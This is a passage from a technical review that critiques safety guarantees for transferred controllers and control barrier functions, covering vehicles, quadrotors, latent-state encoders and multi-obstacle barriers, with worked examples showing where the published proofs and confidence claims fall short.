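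M/(δ²NN̂).

For the vehicle, M = 0.1, δ = 0.02 and N = N̂ = 200, which gives 0.6% and seems to justify a confidence of 99%.

This calculation treats the 40,000 combinations as independent, but they come from only 400 draws. If V varied only with the target's noise, each of the 200 target draws would give the same value 200 times, and the average would be only as accurate as an average of 200 numbers. Its variance can therefore be as large as M/200 = 0.0005, instead of M/40,000. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the error probability by 0.0005/0.0004 = 1.25, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Reaching 99% confidence would take 25,000 draws for each system.

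The table shows the effect on the three transfers with a claimed guarantee. The last column gives the confidence that Chebyshev's inequality supports at a single grid point in the worst case M allows.

| Transfer | State variables | Pairs of states in the grid | Draws per system | Claimed confidence | Supported at one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 1 to 2 | 9.6 million | 100 | 99% | 95.7% |
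| Vehicle | 3 to 5 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 200 | 99% | none |
| Pendulum, one joint to two | 2 to 4 | 10¹⁸ | 100 | 99% | 50% |

Even with independent pairs, the confidence would apply to each grid point separately, whereas the proof requires every point to be right at once. The same weakness limited one of Wu and colleagues' theorems to a single step. Dividing the permitted error among 6 × 10²⁷ points is infeasible with Chebyshev's inequality, because the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of points. With Hoeffding's inequality, it grows only with the logarithm of that number. If V varied over a range of about 2.4, roughly half a million independent pairs of noise values would be enough for the whole vehicle grid.

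A more basic problem is that Nadali and colleagues can't have checked the conditions at every point of the vehicle grid they describe. One pass through the grid would take almost 200 years at 10¹⁸ checks per second, and they report that training converged in two hours. They give no guarantee for a fourth transfer, to a ship, because a guarantee would need too many samples. The ship's two models have nine state variables in total, only one more than the vehicle's.

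The conditions also require the sample average of V to be at least δ below its current value at every pair of states. This is impossible on a bounded set, and Nadali and colleagues' earlier transfer methods had the same problem. The finite-horizon version avoids it by allowing V to grow by c_V.

The 99% confidence is therefore unsupported, as is the 0.9287 that depends on it. Only the simulation result remains. With 95% confidence, the sampled starts have a separation rate below about 0.7% over 300 steps.

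### Transferred control barrier functions

Another approach transfers a safety filter rather than a complete policy. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues, February 2026) proposed the transferred control barrier function for deterministic systems in continuous time, with an infinite-horizon guarantee.

The controller doesn't simulate the source. Instead it computes, for each target state x, the source state Π(x) that makes V smallest. If b is a control barrier function for the source, the function for the target is

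b_T(x) = b(Π(x)) − φ(V(Π(x), x)).

The margin φ grows with V, so the target must stay farther from danger when it resembles the source less. The interface here works in the opposite direction, turning an input for the target into one for the source. A quadratic program then filters the target's proposed input, as with an ordinary control barrier function.

The margin has to satisfy

φ′(s)α_V(s) ≥ α_b(φ(s)) + r(s),

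where α_V is the rate at which V shrinks, α_b the rate at which b may fall, and r the effect of mismatched dynamics. If there is no mismatch and the rates are α_V(s) = c_V s and α_b(s) = c_b s, with c_V now a rate of decrease, the solution is φ(s) = η(s/s₀)^(c_b/c_V). The engineer can choose any positive η, however small.

The condition is therefore incomplete. It controls how b_T changes over time, but it doesn't ensure that the margin covers the distance between the two outputs. If V allows the target to be 0.3 metres from the source, φ must also account for those 0.3 metres. Otherwise b_T can be positive while the target is touching an obstacle.

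The proof has another gap. A control barrier function guarantees that some input satisfies its inequality, but Bousias and colleagues apply the inequality to every input. If that were valid, the target would be safe under any controller and wouldn't need a filter. A correct proof has to show that, at each state, the target has an input whose counterpart in the source satisfies the inequality.

Their own example fails this test. The source is a point that can accelerate in any direction, and the target is a quadrotor, whose thrust acts only along its axis. Suppose an obstacle has radius 1 metre, and the quadrotor is level, 2 metres from the obstacle's centre at the same height, flying straight at it at 0.75 metres per second. With h = d² − 1, where d is the distance from the centre, and a first gain of 1, their barrier is b = dh/dt + h. Here h = 3 and dh/dt = −3, so b = 0. The quadrotor is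 on the boundary of the supposedly safe set, where b must not fall. But its thrust is vertical and can't slow the approach, so b falls at a rate of 1.875 whatever the motors do. The quadrotor would have to tilt first, and the barrier doesn't account for the time this takes. The same problem occurs on the boundary for every positive gain.

In the reported simulation, the quadrotor follows a planned path through spherical obstacles. The filtered trajectory avoids all of them, including some that the unfiltered one would hit. The margin is zero throughout because the closest source state has exactly the quadrotor's position and velocity, which makes V = 0. The extra clearance comes from enlarged obstacle radii, although Bousias and colleagues regard the result as confirmation of the margin's role.

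### When a representation leaves out part of the state

In robots that work from camera images, the simpler system is often learned. An encoder, usually a neural network, compresses the physical state x into a representation z, which consists of a few numbers. A learned model predicts how z changes, and a filter enforces a barrier φ(z). In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) ask when such a barrier makes the physical system safe. Their results are for deterministic systems in continuous time and cover an infinite horizon.

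Errors in the learned model have a limited cost. Suppose the model's prediction of dz/dt is wrong by at most m, the slope of φ is at most L, and the filter keeps dφ/dt ≥ −αφ in the model. In reality

dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lm.

If φ starts at or above −Lm/α, it cannot fall below that level, because the right-hand side is zero there. With L = 1, m = 0.2 and α = 4, the level is −0.05.

The second cost comes from states that share the same z. Let h be the true safety function, which is negative when the physical state is unsafe. For each z, Mootz and colleagues choose one reference state and require φ(z) to be no greater than h there. The fibre defect D is the largest amount by which h can be lower at another reachable state with the same z. Together these give

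h(x(t)) ≥ −(Lm/α + D).

To guarantee h ≥ 0, the engineer has to raise the filter's threshold by both margins and check that the barrier inequality still holds at the new threshold.

D can be infinite even if the model is perfect. Mootz and colleagues prove this with a system that has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = u, dx₂/dt = x₂ + bx₁,

where b is a constant. The encoder keeps only x₁, and the true safety function is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂. Let u be zero. A run from (0, 0) stays there, with h = 1. From (0, 0.01), x₂ grows as 0.01eᵗ, and h becomes negative after about 5.3 time units. In both runs z and u are always zero, so no function of z can certify safety for both. No monitor that sees only z and u can tell them apart either, and the model of z makes no error at all.

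The example works only because the discarded variable x₂ never affects z, x₂ grows without limit, and h falls without limit as x₂ grows. If h were 1 − x₁ − 0.5 tanh(x₂), the certificate φ(z) = 0.5 − z would work, because tanh never exceeds 1. If x₂ shrank towards a finite value, D would be finite.

For linear systems, an engineer can test this before training a policy or a barrier. The engineer finds the hidden directions of the state, which never show up in z, and checks whether h depends on any that grow. If h doesn't, D is finite, as long as the visible part of the state stays bounded and no hidden direction lies exactly between growth and decay. If h does, no continuous certificate exists, under mild conditions on the starting states.

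For example, when a cart balances a pole, an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed retains enough information to balance the pole but discards the cart's position. In two runs with identical representations and inputs, the cart ran off opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 seconds in one run and 1.8 seconds in the other.

Mootz and colleagues then trained 60 encoders for the cart, half with an extra objective that made the cart's position recoverable from z. The table compares the two groups. A bound is usable if it leaves at least some states where the estimated margins permit a guarantee.

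| | Ordinary encoders | Encoders that retain position |
|---|---|---|
| Model error, average | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Estimated fibre defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Usable bound at α = 4 | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The ordinary encoders look slightly better on model error alone. The cart left the track with the missing thirtieth ordinary encoder but stayed on it with all the others. The last row therefore compares what the bound can establish, not how safely the controllers behaved. All the margins are estimates from sampled runs, so even the usable bounds are not proofs.

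The same limit applies to stochastic systems. A certificate B(x) over an infinite horizon is never below the probability of failure from x. If B depends only on z, it must be at least the failure probability of the most dangerous state that shares that z. If an encoder maps a safe state and one that is almost certain to fail to the same z, B is therefore close to 1 for both.

### One barrier for every obstacle

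Coordinates can also discard information by design. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) train one neural control barrier function in coordinates that describe a vehicle relative to a single obstacle. The controller then evaluates this function once for each obstacle on a new map, without retraining. The theory is for deterministic systems in continuous time.

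Such a transfer is valid if the coordinates determine their own rate of change, in which case Bhave and Khound call them closed. Distance and closing speed, for example, are not closed. A vehicle that passes an obstacle sideways starts to move away from it even without steering, so the change in closing speed also depends on the sideways speed. For coordinates like these, Bhave and Khound introduce generalized closure, in which the missing information can take any value in a set that the engineer can compute from the coordinates.

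The barrier must then allow a suitable input for every value in that set. If it does so throughout a bounded region of relative coordinates, the barrier condition holds for every obstacle on every map. The vehicle stays safe until it leaves the region, provided that at each moment a single input satisfies the conditions for all obstacles at once.

A rank test shows in advance when information may be missing. Let n be the number of state variables and p the number of quantities that describe an obstacle. Moving the vehicle and the obstacle together doesn't change the situation, so each independent movement of this kind removes one quantity that matters. With g such movements, the coordinates need

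n + p − g

independent quantities. Their rank is the number they actually contain.

| System | n | p | g | Needed | Coordinates | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 3 | 2 | 7 | without the direction to the obstacle | 6 |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 3 | 2 | 7 | with the direction to the obstacle | 7 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 4 | 4 | 12 | nine quantities that ignore compass heading | 9 |
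| Quadrotor | 12 | 4 | 4 | 12 | position, velocity and gravity as seen from the vehicle | 12 |

When the rank is low, symmetry doesn't guarantee closure, but the transfer can still work if the barrier allows for the missing information. Even a sufficient rank isn't a guarantee, because the aircraft coordinates have rank 7 and still don't determine whether the sideways motion is left or right, so the barrier has to cover both cases.

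For the planar aircraft, the missing direction matters because of gravity. An aircraft approaching an obstacle from below can brake only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity slow it. From above, it can brake harder by using its engine. Bhave and Khound tested both sets of coordinates on fast approaches from below. Braking alone would have prevented a collision from 65 of the starts. The aircraft still collided from 16 of these when the coordinates omitted the direction, and from 5 when they included it. On approaches from above, the two barriers performed about equally well.

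For the quadrotor, they sampled states near the boundary of the safe set and checked the barrier condition at each one. Among the sampled states in which the vehicle wasn't rotating, the condition held at only 69.6% with the nine quantities, compared with 99.1% with the coordinates of rank 12. The transfer theorem requires the condition to hold over a region, which checks at sampled states don't prove.

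In simulation, the quadrotor had no collisions in 576 runs from rest, half of them on maps not used in development. But the controller also had a check that predicted the result of each input and braked if the prediction was unsafe. Without this check, 5 of the 576 runs ended in a collision. With the check but no barrier, the quadrotor collided in 10 to 23 of 288 runs, depending on how far ahead the check predicted. The theory doesn't cover the check. It also doesn't account for the controller holding each input for 0.05 seconds, during which the barrier can fall faster than the continuous-time condition allows.
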